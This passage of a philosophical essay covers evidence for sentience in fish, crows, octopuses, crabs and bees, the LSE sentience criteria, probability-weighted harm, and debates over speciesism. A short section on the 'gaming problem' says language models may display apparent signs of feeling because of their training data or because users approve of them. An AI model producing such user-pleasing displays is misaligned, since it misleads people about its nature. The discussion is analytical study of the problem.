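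The article drew more than forty commentaries and replies. In *A single strand of argument with unfounded conclusion*, Elwood (2016) objects that vertebrates and invertebrates see well with completely different receptors and nervous systems. Birch and colleagues similarly point out that nobody would call an octopus blind just because its eye is organised differently from a mammal's.

The comparison with vision is good evidence that different structures can perform the same function. It doesn't quite refute Key, because he stated his principle for vertebrates, and octopuses are invertebrates. Pain may also differ from vision in a way that weakens the comparison. An animal that uses light to find prey and avoid obstacles can see, in at least one ordinary sense, whatever else is true of it. Functionalists and their opponents disagree about whether an animal that does everything pain enables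 it to do must also be in pain.

The move from the second step to the conclusion is also weak. Finding that humans cannot feel pain without a certain brain region would not show that fish need it. A petrol engine cannot run without spark plugs, but a diesel engine has none. The philosopher Adam Shriver questions whether the evidence establishes even the claim about humans, arguing that Key does not adequately address contrary evidence from people with damage to the cortical areas involved in pain. If people with such damage can still suffer, those areas are not necessary for suffering even in humans.

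In his reply, Key says some commentators misread him as claiming that an animal without a human cortex can neither behave in complex ways nor feel pain. This clarification makes his position more flexible, since a different brain might in principle have the features he requires. But he then needs to say what those features do and show that no other arrangement in a fish's brain does the same thing, which would make the dispute about function, with anatomy as the evidence.

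Key and his critics also disagree about who has the burden of proof. Key later placed it on people who claim that fish feel pain, whereas Anil Seth argued that nobody can or should rule fish pain out. This disagreement depends partly on whether it would be worse to hurt fish that feel pain or to protect fish that don't, so anatomy cannot settle it.

### Crows and a faint grey square

Birds lack a neocortex, but crows can learn a complicated way of reporting what they have seen. In *A neural correlate of sensory consciousness in a corvid bird* (2020), Nieder, Wagener and Rinnert recorded from single neurons in two carrion crows while the birds reported whether a grey square had appeared on a screen.

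The square appeared for 0.3 seconds in half the trials, and the screen stayed black in the other half. Some squares were so faint that the crow detected them only about half the time. After 2.5 more seconds of blackness, a coloured cue signalled how to answer. If the crow had seen a square, it had to move its head for a red cue and keep still for a blue one. If it had seen nothing, the rule was reversed. The crow therefore could not prepare its movement before the cue, so any earlier brain activity that matched its answer was not simply a plan to move.

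Wagener and Nieder later reanalysed the recordings in *Conscious Experience of Stimulus Presence and Absence Is Actively Encoded by Neurons*. The crows completed about 41,000 trials, and the electrodes recorded 480 neurons in the nidopallium caudolaterale, an area involved in birds' higher cognition. Of these neurons, 262 responded differently to a clear square and a blank screen, and 165 did so during the delay. Of those 165, 47 also fired differently depending on whether the crow later reported seeing a faint square, even though the faint squares were equally bright. Nineteen of the 47 fired more when the crow reported a square, and 28 fired more when it reported none.

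The signal in any one cell was weak. The firing of a typical neuron in this group predicted the crow's answer about a faint square with a score of about 0.65, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Wagener and Nieder had selected the neurons partly for distinguishing between these answers, so the score probably overstates how well they predict it. A fairer test uses only trials with no square, and compares those in which the crow correctly reported nothing with those in which it wrongly reported a square. Wagener and Nieder did not use this comparison to select neurons, and the score for it was only about 0.55, though still reliably above chance.

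The crow results challenge the idea that this sort of work requires a layered cortex. In *Consciousness without cortex*, Nieder (2021) argues that birds and mammals evolved their main integrating centres independently after their lineages separated about 320 million years ago. The two centres grow from different parts of the embryonic brain and contain different types of cell, but they are wired similarly, with feedback loops and hubs that link many specialised areas. This pattern would encourage someone who thinks that the role matters more than the parts.

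Maldarelli and Güntürkün (2025), in *Conscious birds*, point out that the sensory areas of a bird's brain have layers and columns, so birds do have something like a cortex. The area studied in the crow experiment lacks this structure, but it receives information from areas that have it. They also conclude that the crow data fit several theories of consciousness without favouring any of them.

The neurobiologist Yoram Gutfreund makes a more basic objection in *Neuroscience of animal consciousness* (2024). He argues that the crows made perceptual decisions, and that deciding whether a square appeared might involve no felt experience. When the stimulus is the same and the choice varies, something in the brain has to vary with the choice. If that were enough for consciousness, he argues, every animal that makes choices using noisy information would be conscious.

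The experiment cannot rule out that crows decide without feeling, as Gutfreund argues. But he believes that no experiment on any animal could rule this out, so his objection is no reason to think crows are worse candidates for sentience than monkeys. A more specific limitation for a theory of sentience is that a grey square is neither pleasant nor painful, so even if the neurons do track a crow's conscious sight, the experiment would not show that anything feels good or bad to the crow.

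Later work extends the crow findings but does not repeat the original test. Wagener and Nieder reanalysed data from the same two birds, so their results are not a replication. *Neuronal correlates of endogenous selective attention in the endbrain of crows* (2025) found that neurons in the same unlayered area track what a crow is paying attention to, which suggests that attention does not need neocortical layers either.

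### Octopuses, hermit crabs and bumblebees

Other experimenters have looked for signs that something feels bad to an animal. In a study published in 2021, the neuroscientist Robyn Crook injected octopuses with acetic acid in one arm and then kept each animal in a particular chamber. *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems* (2026) summarises the results. These octopuses groomed the injection site and later avoided the chamber. They also came to prefer a chamber where they had received lidocaine, a local anaesthetic. Octopuses injected with harmless saline instead of acid showed no such preference, so lidocaine did not seem attractive in itself. The natural interpretation is that the injured animals valued relief.

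The same paper reports a criticism by Schnell and colleagues that Crook had no group that received acid and then went through the same training with saline instead of lidocaine. Octopuses in that group might also have come to prefer the second chamber, perhaps because the sting was fading by then. The missing group matters because the argument depends on the drug having caused the preference, but it matters less to the finding that octopuses avoid a place where they were hurt.

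Older experiments make it unlikely that this avoidance is just a reflex in the arm. *Designing Brains for Pain* (2018) describes octopuses that could not see and had to tell two objects apart by touch. One object brought food and the other a mild electric shock, and within a few trials the octopuses pushed away the one that shocked them. After surgeons removed the whole upper part of the brain, octopuses could no longer learn this and repeatedly accepted the object that gave the shock. Learning to avoid the shock therefore depends on the central brain, but it is unclear from these experiments whether the octopuses lost a feeling or only the ability to learn from it.

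Hermit crabs live in empty snail shells and strongly prefer some species of shell to others. In 2009 Robert Elwood, whose reply to Key appears above, and Mirjam Appel gave crabs small electric shocks inside their shells. Only shocked crabs came out, and fewer came out of shells of a preferred species. Most shocked crabs stayed inside, but when Elwood and Appel later offered them a new shell, they approached it sooner, inspected it for less time and were more likely to move in than unshocked crabs.

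A simple reflex would not depend on the quality of the shell, so the crabs seem to weigh the shock against something else they want. The shock also changed how they chose their next shell, so its effect outlasted the shock itself. But an engineer could build a device that leaves its shelter whenever a damage signal exceeds a threshold set by the shelter's quality, and few people would think it suffers. The experiment is evidence that crabs have one part of the pain role, but much weaker evidence that they have the rest.

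In 2022, Matilda Gibbons and colleagues found a similar trade-off in bumblebees. They offered bees feeders that were either unheated or heated to 55 °C, a temperature bees normally avoid. The heated feeders contained a 40% sugar solution, and the unheated ones contained 10% to 40%. When both kinds were equally sweet, the bees avoided the heated feeders. The less sweet the unheated feeders were, the more often the bees fed from the heated ones.

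The bees chose between differently coloured feeders using what they had learned about the colours, so it is hard to explain the result by supposing that sugar dulls the heat sensors in a bee's feet or mouthparts. The bee's brain must combine a remembered danger with a remembered reward. Gibbons and colleagues describe this as consistent with pain-like experience. A trade-off can show little more than that, because a bee could compare the two options without finding the heat unpleasant.

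Hermit crabs and bumblebees come close to meeting Putnam's conditions for feeling pain, which included ranking outcomes and learning from experience. For a functionalist who thinks the role of pain is as simple as Putnam suggested, that is strong evidence that these animals feel pain. A functionalist who thinks the role also involves anxiety, or a belief that something is wrong with the body, would need more evidence.

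### The LSE criteria

Because each experiment tests only part of the role, Birch and colleagues combined many kinds of evidence. They reviewed over 300 studies of cephalopods, such as octopuses and squid, and decapods, such as crabs and lobsters, and asked whether each group of animals meets eight criteria:

1. It has nociceptors.
2. It has brain regions that integrate information from different senses.
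3. Nerve pathways connect the nociceptors to those regions.
4. Painkillers, anaesthetics or the animal's own signalling chemicals change its response to harmful stimuli in a way that fits with pain.
5. It trades the avoidance of harm against rewards.
6. It protects injured parts of its body flexibly, for example by tending wounds.
7. It learns to associate harmful stimuli with neutral ones, or learns new ways to avoid harm.
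8. When injured, it shows that it values a painkiller or anaesthetic.

The list revises an influential 1991 list for vertebrates by Jane Smith and Kenneth Boyd. One criterion on the older list was responding to harm in a way "functionally similar" to humans, which a simple reflex could satisfy. Another was a lasting change in the animal's response, which even jellyfish and sea anemones show, although they have no central nervous system. Birch and colleagues tried to choose behaviour that requires central processing.

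They rated their confidence that each group satisfies each criterion on a six-level scale, from very high confidence to none. Medium confidence means they had some concerns about the reliability of the evidence, and low confidence means there was little evidence either way. They then counted the criteria that each group satisfies with high or very high confidence. Seven or more make the evidence of sentience "very strong", five or six "strong", and three or four "substantial".

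| Group | Criteria met with high or very high confidence | Evidence of sentience |
|---|---|---|
| Octopuses | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8 | Very strong |
| True crabs | 1, 2, 4, 6, 7 | Strong |
| Squid and cuttlefish | 1, 2, 3, 7 | Substantial |
| Hermit crabs and their relatives | 1, 2, 6 | Substantial |
| Clawed lobsters and crayfish | 1, 2, 4 | Substantial |
| Spiny lobsters and caridean shrimps | 1, 2 | Less than substantial |
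| Nautiluses and penaeid shrimps | 1 | Less than substantial |

The low scores mostly reflect a lack of research. Scientists have studied octopuses and true crabs closely but penaeid shrimps very little. Birch and colleagues found no group that clearly fails any criterion, and they stress that weak evidence of sentience is not evidence that an animal lacks it. The government chose these animals because people already thought they might be sentient, so the absence of clear failures is less surprising. Birch and colleagues note that jellyfish might well have failed.

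The grades depend on a simple count of criteria, so a problem with one experiment can change them. Octopuses reach "very strong" with exactly seven criteria, including valuing an anaesthetic when injured. If the missing control group in Crook's study lowered confidence in that criterion to medium, octopuses would drop to "strong". Nicola Clayton, who wrote the foreword, also wonders whether some criteria tend to go together, such as the two that concern painkillers. If they do, meeting both is weaker evidence than meeting two independent criteria.

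Some of the criteria are stronger evidence of feeling than others. In principle, an animal could get a "substantial" rating by meeting only the first three, which are about anatomy, even if nobody had ever seen it behave as if it were in pain. Clayton finds the eighth criterion convincing on its own, but thinks some associative learning could occur without sentience.

More recent evidence about true crabs is mixed. In *Effects of Acetic Acid and Morphine in Shore Crabs, Carcinus maenas*, Barr and Elwood (2024) found that crabs rubbed a leg injected with acid and held it off the floor, and that some cast the leg off. This supports the sixth criterion. But morphine did not reduce these responses, although it changed the crabs' behaviour in other ways. This casts doubt on morphine as a painkiller for crabs, but a crab could still meet the fourth criterion by responding to another drug or to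 its own signalling chemicals. Morphine's failure would have counted more heavily under Smith and Boyd's list, which gave special importance to opioids.

Birch and colleagues recommended that UK welfare law cover all cephalopods and decapods, and LSE's *Octopuses, crabs and lobsters to be recognised as sentient beings* (2021) says the government agreed to do this. Birch and colleagues included nautiluses, which met only one criterion with high confidence, by generalising from better-studied relatives. They defend this by pointing out that existing law already protects all vertebrates on the basis of a few laboratory species, such as rats. So ancestry still matters even where behaviour provides the main evidence, though the comparison is now between nautiluses and octopuses rather than between either of them and humans.

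### Different brains, the same kind of cell

If octopuses, crows and bumblebees are all sentient, then sentience does not require a layered cortex or the general plan of a vertebrate brain. It would have evolved in several kinds of brain, and a theory that identifies pain with activity in the human cortex would be too narrow. Putnam had this sort of multiple realization in mind when he compared mammals with molluscs.

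Evidence from animals such as crows and octopuses falls well short of showing that sentience can exist without neurons. All these animals have cells that carry electrical signals and influence one another through chemical synapses. Comparing crows with octopuses varies the architecture but not the kind of cell, so it can't show whether sentience depends on the kind of cell.

These animals most likely all have neurons because they inherited them. The common ancestor of vertebrates, molluscs and arthropods probably had nerve cells, and larger brains evolved from those. Some biologists think that other lineages, such as the comb jellies in Block's argument, evolved nerve cells separately, but these experiments did not include them. Every plausibly sentient animal has neurons, but one would therefore expect this whether or not neurons are necessary for sentience.

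Godfrey-Smith draws a different lesson from the same variety. He thinks that features which differ greatly between animals, such as a cortex, are probably not essential to sentience, whereas features common to very different nervous systems may be. He describes an experiment in which flies saw two objects that flickered at different rates. Flies usually attend to the larger object, but they became more likely to attend to the smaller one when the experimenters paired it with activation of a reward circuit in the fly's brain. A faster rhythm in the brain then synchronized with the smaller object's flicker, which shows that a brain rhythm can follow attention in an animal without a cortex.

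Godfrey-Smith's approach is a reasonable way to look for what matters, but it cannot distinguish a feature that sentience requires from one that all animals happen to have inherited. These rhythms may be necessary for any sentient being, or animals may simply never have had to do without them.

The LSE criteria cannot answer the question either, because they assume a nervous system. A robot without one could not meet the first four as Birch and colleagues define them, but it would meet three of the others if it traded harm against reward, protected its damaged parts and learned to avoid danger. It would then count as showing "substantial" evidence of sentience. Whether that verdict would be sensible depends on how the robot came to behave as it does.

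### The gaming problem

The same behaviour is much weaker evidence in a language model, which has learned from human descriptions of pain and what people do to avoid it. Developers also train such models to give answers that users like. A model may therefore show apparent signs of feeling because they are in its training data or because users approve of them. Birch calls this the gaming problem, though the model need not intend to deceive anyone.

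The problem is like an exam whose answers have leaked. A high mark no longer shows whether a student understands the subject, because a student who understood nothing could have got the same mark.

In 2024, Geoff Keeling, Winnie Street and colleagues asked several language models to score as many points as possible in a simple game, and told them that the best-scoring option would also cause them pain. Some models gave up points once the stated pain was intense enough. This resembles the motivational trade-off a hermit crab makes when it leaves a good shell to escape a strong shock, but the models, unlike the crab, had been trained on text about avoiding pain.

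Probability theory explains why this matters. The strength of a piece of behaviour as evidence depends on this ratio:

P(behaviour | sentient) ÷ P(behaviour | not sentient)

Suppose, for illustration, that a sentient crab would make the trade-off with probability 0.8 and a non-sentient one with probability 0.2. The likelihood ratio is 4, so seeing a crab make the trade-off should raise the probability that it is sentient from 0.5 to 0.8. For a language model, the two probabilities might be 0.9 and 0.85, because it has learned from so many human examples. The ratio is then about 1.06, and the same behavior should raise the probability of sentience only from 0.5 to about 0.51.

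Functionalists can accept this difference without treating silicon as inferior. A model's answer may come from a process that predicts what a person would write, without any internal state that plays the role of pain. Similarly, when a parrot has learned to say "that hurts", its saying so is poor evidence of pain, even though the parrot is made of the right sort of tissue. If it also stops using one wing and guards it, that is much better evidence, because nobody taught it to do that.

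Training can weaken evidence from animals too. The crows moved their heads on a red cue because experimenters had rewarded them for it, and the movements alone would be weak evidence about experience. But the crows had not learned from human descriptions of seeing, and the experimenters could compare the crows' responses with their brain activity.

One possible solution is to train a model on text that contains nothing about feelings and see whether it talks about them anyway, but it would be very hard to remove every trace of feeling from enough text to train a capable model. Birch recommends looking inside the system for computational features that theories connect with sentience, rather than relying on what it says. This avoids the problem of answers leaking in from the training text, but it assumes that the right computations could be enough for sentience, which biological naturalists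 reject. The gaming problem also doesn't apply to every artificial system. Birch's virtual insects, which evolved wound-tending without any human examples, would provide evidence more like the evidence we get from crabs.

### Weighting a harm by the probability of sentience

People have to make decisions about crabs and shrimps before anyone settles what they feel. One approach is to multiply the harm an animal would suffer if it is sentient by the probability that it is:

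expected harm = number of animals × probability of sentience × harm to each if sentient

Suppose a welfare inspector can afford to prevent the painful slaughter of either 100 hens or 150 crabs. The numbers are illustrative. She gives hens a 0.95 probability of sentience and crabs 0.6, and she assumes that a bad death would reduce either animal's welfare by 10 units if it is sentient.

Hens: 100 × 0.95 × 10 = 950

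Crabs: 150 × 0.6 × 10 = 900

She should help the hens, though only just. With 160 crabs the figure would be 960, and she should help the crabs.

A fellow inspector also arrives at 900 for the 150 crabs. He is certain that crabs are sentient but gives them a lower status, and thinks their suffering deserves only 0.6 of the weight of equal suffering in a hen. The first inspector is unsure whether crabs suffer, but thinks that if they do, their suffering matters exactly as much as equal suffering in a hen.

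The two inspectors would respond differently to new evidence. If research persuaded the first inspector that crabs are as likely to be sentient as hens, her figure for the crabs would rise to 1,425 and she would help them instead. Her colleague's figure would not change, because he was already certain. She also has a reason to spend some of her budget on research into crab pain, and he does not, at least if his only question is whether crabs feel it.

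The two inspectors also face different risks. If whatever makes crabs sentient is common to the whole species, either all of the first inspector's 150 crabs are sentient or none are. She faces a 60% chance that neglecting them allows 1,500 units of suffering and a 40% chance that it allows none. Her colleague is certain that neglect allows 1,500 units but chooses to count them as 900. Someone who especially wanted to avoid the worst outcome might give the crabs more protection than the first inspector's expected figure of 900 suggests.

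The probabilities in this example do not come from the LSE review. "Strong evidence" is a grade for the quantity and quality of research, and Birch and colleagues do not convert it into a probability. A shrimp could have a low grade and still have a high probability of sentience if its relatives are good candidates. The example also assumes that a crab and a hen can suffer equally badly, which depends on their welfare ranges, not on how likely they are to be sentient.

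Multiplication can give very large totals for animals that people consider unlikely to be sentient. If shrimps had only a 0.01 probability of being sentient, saving 100,000 of them from the same harm would count for 10,000 units, more than ten times the total for the hens. Some people see this as a reason to take shrimps seriously. Others think it shows that very small probabilities should not control decisions, particularly when nobody knows whether the probability is 0.01 or 0.0001.

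Birch's framework avoids the calculation. Under it, once the evidence makes an animal a sentience candidate, people should take precautions in proportion to the risk, without first agreeing on a probability. This is easier to apply when experts disagree, but an animal that falls just short of being a candidate may get no protection. The vet's decision is simpler than the inspector's because the vet has plenty of anaesthetic, so even a modest chance that the island animal feels pain is enough reason to use it.

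## The case that species or relationship matters in itself

A woman might accept that a hen's pain and a farmer's pain are the same functional state and equally unpleasant, and still think the farmer's pain should come first because he is human, or because he is her husband. Functionalism about sentience gives her no reason to change her mind, because it is a theory of what pain is, and she claims that other things matter besides pain. She can even agree that being made of flesh doesn't matter morally in itself.

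### The argument from species overlap

Most people who put humans first justify this by citing something humans can do, such as speak, reason or tell right from wrong. Philosophers test these justifications with the argument from species overlap, whose older name is the argument from marginal cases.

1. Some humans have no more of the ability than some animals have.
2. If lacking the ability made it permissible to farm animals or use them in painful experiments, it would be permissible to do the same to those humans.
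3. It is not permissible to do that to those humans.

Therefore, lacking the ability does not make it permissible to do it to animals.

Infants lack these abilities too, but most will acquire them, so philosophers usually discuss adults with the most profound intellectual disabilities. McMahan (2005), in *Our Fellow Creatures*, considers humans whose psychological capacities and potential are comparable to an animal's. He reports that the philosopher Eva Kittay doubts whether anyone can be certain that a particular human fits this description. McMahan thinks it would be surprising if no human did, because human brain development ranges from infants who never become conscious to ordinary adults. The argument has some force even if Kittay is right, since few people would stop protecting a man if tests showed that he fit the description.

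The argument requires only consistency, which people could also achieve by treating the disabled man worse, though hardly anyone wants that. The philosophers discussed below deny that his protection depends on his abilities, or at least on the abilities he actually has. They therefore reject what James Rachels called moral individualism, the view that how people may treat an individual depends on that individual's own characteristics, not its group memberships.

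### Williams and loyalty to humanity

In his posthumously published lecture *The Human Prejudice* (2006), Williams starts from how people respond to one another. When we hear that human beings are trapped in a burning building, we send help just because they are human, without first asking how well they can reason.

Williams argues that this requires only that humans be more important to us than other creatures are, which he finds unsurprising, since we are human. It doesn't imply that humans are more important from the point of view of the universe, because he thinks the universe has no point of view. He then asks why Singer, who gives special weight to killing rational and self-aware beings, thinks those abilities are relevant and being human is not. If the answer is that we value the abilities, Williams replies that we value being human too. If the answer is that the world is simply better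 for containing them, he thinks this brings back the cosmic ranking that everyone was supposed to have given up.

Singer also answers that pain is bad for the one who has it, whatever anybody else values, whereas an animal's species is not in itself good or bad for it. The bioethicist Julian Savulescu similarly holds that the badness of pain is itself a reason to relieve it. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, defends Williams by pointing out that he rejected reasons of this kind, which don't depend on what a person could come to care about. Grau adds that if such reasons do exist, there might also be a reason to care about humanity. That is possible, but it is easier to see why pain would provide a reason than why species would.

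Williams also attacks a device that many utilitarians use to correct for bias, an imaginary observer who takes in everyone's suffering equally. He thinks that anyone who did this, even for a few seconds, would find it an unendurable nightmare and want to annihilate the planet. Singer and Savulescu object that Williams leaves out the pleasure the observer would also take in. Grau replies that an observer who at all resembled a sane person would be too tormented for the pleasure to be much consolation. Grau may be right about the observer's feelings, but a judge can weigh two victims' injuries fairly without feeling them, and Singer needs only that sort of impartiality.

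Williams's last example is harder for Singer. Benevolent, fair-minded aliens arrive, study human history and conclude that this part of the universe will not improve until humans are gone. Williams thinks people who reject species loyalty might have to help the aliens, and he ends by asking, "Which side are you on?" According to Grau, Singer answers that he is on the side that does what is right, though he thinks it far-fetched that a fair judge could reach the aliens' verdict. The example is awkward for someone who decides such questions by adding up welfare. But a person who thinks it wrong to kill unwilling innocents for the greater good could resist the aliens without loyalty to her species. She would have to defend peaceful aliens against humans for the same reason.

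Williams compares loyalty to one's species with loyalty to an ethnic group, which raises the question of whether his argument would also allow racial preference. Clarke and Savulescu (2021), in *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status*, object that "he's white" may seem as compelling a reason to a white supremacist as "it's a human being" seems to Williams. Williams thinks the two cases differ because racists who had to justify themselves seldom cited race alone, and also made false claims about intelligence or character. He adds that the people they oppressed could demand a justification, which no animal can do.

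These differences are real, but racism is wrong even without false beliefs, and even when its victims cannot demand a justification. A nurse who neglects newborn babies of another race is still a racist. Williams would do better to say that the babies are human, so neglecting them violates loyalty to humanity. This is a good answer to anyone who excludes other races from moral concern, but it works less well against someone who agrees that all humans count and claims an extra loyalty to his own race.

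Savulescu also argues that species membership is arbitrary. He imagines discovering that half the people we know are made of silicon, and thinks we probably wouldn't be much bothered. Grau replies that Williams has in mind the ordinary idea of a human being, which is older than genetics, and that people would still regard their silicon neighbours as human. Grau's reply seems right, but it means that carbon, DNA and a cerebral cortex carry no weight in Williams's defence. The defence covers those whom people recognise as fellow humans, and people have sometimes refused to recognise members of their own species.

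### Diamond on what a human being is

In *Eating Meat and Eating People*, Diamond (1978), herself a vegetarian, finds the usual arguments for vegetarianism obtuse. She points out that, except in extreme need or special rituals, people do not eat amputated limbs or their dead, even those killed in car accidents, whose flesh might be perfectly good. Neither a right to life nor the suffering of the person eaten can explain this. The thought of it would distress the living, but only because of what it is to eat a dead person. A vegetarian who cares only about animals' interests, however, should have no objection to eating a cow killed by lightning.

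Diamond concludes that a person is not something to eat, and that this is part of our concept of a human being. Naming children and burying the dead also help to form that concept. In Dickens's *Hard Times*, Gradgrind calls a pupil "Girl number twenty". On Diamond's account, he has failed to see her as someone to be named, which is unlike cheating her out of an inheritance, in which she would have an interest. Similarly, we think a funeral appropriate for a two-day-old baby but not for a puppy, and comparing their abilities does not explain why.

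If Diamond is right, our duties to human beings are part of the concept of a human being and do not follow from a list of human abilities, so the argument from species overlap cannot undermine them. In *Response to McNaughton*, she recalls describing a human being as someone who has "a human life to lead, as do I". A man with a profound intellectual disability has such a life, whether or not he can reflect on it.

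This explains better than Williams does why many people recoil when a philosopher compares the disabled man with a pig. But it doesn't show that the pig's pain matters less. Hospital staff could hold a funeral for the man and none for the pig, and still think it equally important to relieve the same pain in each. Diamond doesn't suggest otherwise. She objects to where Singer's argument starts, and looks for another way to show people that they have reason to treat animals better. McMahan, in a passage Grau quotes, admits that moral individualists would find it hard to justify our different practices of eating and burial, but asks whether the practices refute the theory or the reverse.

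Bad practices can create concepts too. Diamond says that children learn what a human being is partly by sitting at a table where "WE eat THEM". She sees that this might seem to justify slavery, since children in a slave society learn what slaves are by watching who serves whom. She doubts that it works quite that way, but does not explain why at that point. One possible answer is that slaveholders gave slaves names and orders and blamed them for disobedience, so they could hardly have failed to recognise that they were dealing with people. But some of these practices extend to animals. Diamond notes that a pet has a name and lives in the house, and so has "some part of the character of a person".

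### Members of a rational kind

Carl Cohen gave a more traditional answer to the argument from species overlap in a 1986 defence of biomedical research on animals. In a passage that McMahan quotes, Cohen denies that a disability removes a human being from the moral community, because "the issue is one of kind." In Cohen's view, humans are the kind of being that can normally reason and take moral responsibility. The disabled man belongs to that kind and the pig does not, so the man is protected even if their minds are equally simple.

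*Moral Status* objects that it is arbitrary to pick out the species, because every human also belongs to many other biological kinds, including the primates, the mammals and the vertebrates. Cohen could answer that doctors judge whether a body is developing normally by comparing it with others of its species. That is a good reason to use species in medicine, but it is less clear why species should decide how much someone's pain counts.

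McMahan also argues that belonging to a kind does not by itself make the features typical of that kind part of an individual's nature. To show this, he imagines that the doctrine of original sin is true. All humans are sinful by nature and deserve Hell unless Jesus saves them, but God has made one woman without this sin, and she has never heard of Jesus. If what is typical of her kind determines how she should be treated, God should send her to Hell. Most people would expect a just God to consider whether she herself was sinful.

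McMahan's "superchimp" raises a similar problem. Clarke and Savulescu describe it as a chimpanzee that acquires, perhaps by gene editing, the mental abilities of a ten-year-old child. If full moral status required membership of a rational kind, the superchimp could not have it. Cohen's defenders could avoid this result by saying that a being's status depends on its own abilities or its kind, whichever gives it the higher status. They would then need to explain why membership of a kind can raise an individual's status but never lower it.

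Cohen's kind includes humans of every race, so his view protects them all. But its reasoning resembles that of a prejudiced employer who rejects an able applicant because of his beliefs about her race. The employer, too, judges an individual by what he takes to be typical of a group. The whichever-is-higher rule would prevent this, since nobody could lose by it.

### People who could have been persons

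Kagan (2016), in *What's wrong with speciesism?*, argues that most people are not speciesists. *The Moral Significance of Animal Suffering*, a report of a lecture by Kagan, gives the example of Superman, who belongs to another species. Nobody thinks he matters less because of it. Kagan concludes that what people care about is persons, meaning beings who are self-conscious and at least minimally rational.

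By itself, this view would leave the disabled man with no better claim than an animal with a similar mind. Kagan therefore suggests that it also matters whether a being could have been a person. He calls this modal personism ("modal" refers to what is possible or necessary). For example, a girl who lost oxygen at birth might now have a mind about as complex as a dog's. She would have become a person if her birth had gone well, whereas the dog could never have been one. On Kagan's proposal, her pain matters more than equal pain in the dog. Kagan is not confident that the view can be adequately defended.

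The view does not support racial preference, since race has no bearing on whether someone could have been a person. It is also compatible with functionalism, because two beings in the same functional state can differ in what they might have become.

But it may not protect all humans. McMahan's *On 'Modal Personism'* (2015) notes that Kagan considers a human who lacks the genes for a brain that could support personhood, and who could not have existed with different genes. Kagan doubts that such people exist, but accepts that one would have no higher status than an animal with similar capacities. McMahan thinks the problem is much more common. In his view, each of us is essentially a conscious mind, and a mind that begins in an already damaged brain could never have been a person. Whether the girl's pain counts for more than the dog's would then depend on whether she had become conscious before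 she lost oxygen, which seems an odd basis for deciding how to care for her.

Another difficulty is that Kagan's official definition covers only those who could have been persons but no longer can be, which leaves out healthy newborns. This would give an infant born without most of its brain a higher status than a healthy one, which McMahan finds impossible to believe. Kagan could widen the definition to include potential persons and say that those closer to personhood count for more. McMahan replies that a late foetus might then count for more than a severely disabled adult, and that most people would reject this.

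The wider definition might also include dogs. Suppose scientists could insert genes that made a dog's brain grow gradually over several years until the dog became a person. The dog would then be a potential person, and modal personism would no longer support the idea that being human is special. Kagan could keep the narrow definition to avoid these results, but McMahan thinks that would be arbitrary, because being able to become a person seems at least as important as having lost that ability.

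Kagan also needs to explain why an unrealised possibility should make someone's present pain matter more. Singer (2015), in *Why Speciesism is Wrong*, replies that advocates of natural law ethics commonly defend a similar view, which critics have already discussed at length. *Pessimism About Motivating Modal Personism* expresses doubt that Kagan can get beyond a brute intuition. The girl's loss is a good reason for sadness and for research into safer births, but people do not usually gain a status from what they might have been. For example, a woman who could have been a doctor is not allowed to write prescriptions.

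### Bonds, aid and harm

Relationships seem a more promising reason for treating equally sentient beings differently, because almost everyone accepts that parents may favour their own children. But a relationship gives reasons only to those in it. McMahan imagines Martians capable of moral responsibility. If Cohen were right, the Martians would have to respect the disabled man as they would any other human. If his relationship to other humans were all that protected him, they would owe him special treatment out of respect for the people who cared about him, much as they would owe it to someone's pet.

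In "The Scope of the Argument from Species Overlap" (2014), Oscar Horta argues that the overlap argument also applies to relationships. Some humans have no family or friends, and few people think this makes it permissible to experiment on them. Some animals have closer bonds with people than these humans do.

Bonds seem to justify extra help. Suppose the vet has only one dose of anaesthetic left and the injured dog is her own. She has lived with it for years and it trusts her, so many people would think she may treat it before the island animal, even if both are in equal pain. In the original case she had plenty of anaesthetic and could have helped her dog without leaving the other animal in pain.

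It doesn't follow that the vet may harm the island animal to help her dog, for instance by taking one of the animal's healthy kidneys for a transplant. McMahan makes the general point in *Bernard Williams: A Reminiscence*. A man has a much stronger reason to save his own child than to save a stranger, but his reason not to kill a stranger is not substantially weaker than his reason not to kill his child. A special relationship can strengthen the reasons for helping those inside it without weakening the reasons against harming those outside it.

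People who keep dogs and eat pigs often seem to overlook the difference between having a reason to favour one animal and being permitted to harm another. An owner's bond with her dog explains why she buys food for it and not for a neighbour's dog, but not why she may buy pork from a pig that lived in pain. She might say that the pig feels less, or that the dog needs meat, but those are different arguments, and evidence bears on both.

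Responsibility can also create duties where there is no affection. Someone who takes in a dog and keeps it indoors has made it depend on her for food, and she wrongs it if she lets it starve, even if she has never liked it. A farmer who breeds hens and keeps them in a shed has made them just as dependent on him. His responsibility is a reason to do more for them than for wild birds, and it does not permit him to hurt them. Milburn, in *A novel argument for vegetarianism?*, bases a case against eating meat on respect for the corpses of animals that belong to our political community, so even Diamond's point about the dead may apply to some animals.

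Relationships may also explain why people feel little duty to protect wild animals from one another. Williams thought there was something "altogether crazy" about policing nature, and he was unconvinced by utilitarian excuses for not doing so. McMahan has argued that there is reason to desire the extinction of carnivorous species if people could bring it about with few drawbacks. Someone who takes relationships seriously can say that she must feed her own dog but need not rescue every gazelle. She still may not torment a gazelle, and if its suffering matters at all, she probably has some reason to help when helping is easy.

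Some philosophers treat common humanity as a relationship of this kind. T. M. Scanlon thinks that being "of human born" gives other humans a strong reason to grant a profoundly disabled person the same status as themselves. McMahan doubts that the relationship is significant enough. Parents and children usually have a close personal relationship, and members of a culture have shared values, but two humans may have neither. He thinks shared species is a purely biological relationship, like shared race, and nobody should regard shared race as a ground for loyalty. Grau would object that being human means more than biology, and many people do feel a bond with human strangers. But if feeling a bond were enough, a racist could appeal to his feelings too. A better defence would appeal to what people do for one another, such as caring for children and the sick. Those activities cross racial lines,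 but they also include many dogs and do not obviously include every human.

McMahan allows that loyalty to our species might be useful if it led people to look after its weakest members. But he thinks its overall effect is bad, because the animals that suffer from human indifference far outnumber the disabled people who benefit from human solidarity. Someone could accept his estimate and still want to keep the solidarity if she could separate it from the indifference.

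McMahan, a vegetarian and former doctoral student of Williams, had assumed that Williams must have good arguments for eating meat. When he read the lecture after Williams died, he found it a profound disappointment, or perhaps a relief. He argues that even if being human is a significant relationship, it could justify giving a disabled man more help than an animal with a similar mind, but if the man turned out not to be human, the reasons against tormenting him would be about as strong as before.

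## Whether sentience can mark the moral boundary if functionalism is true

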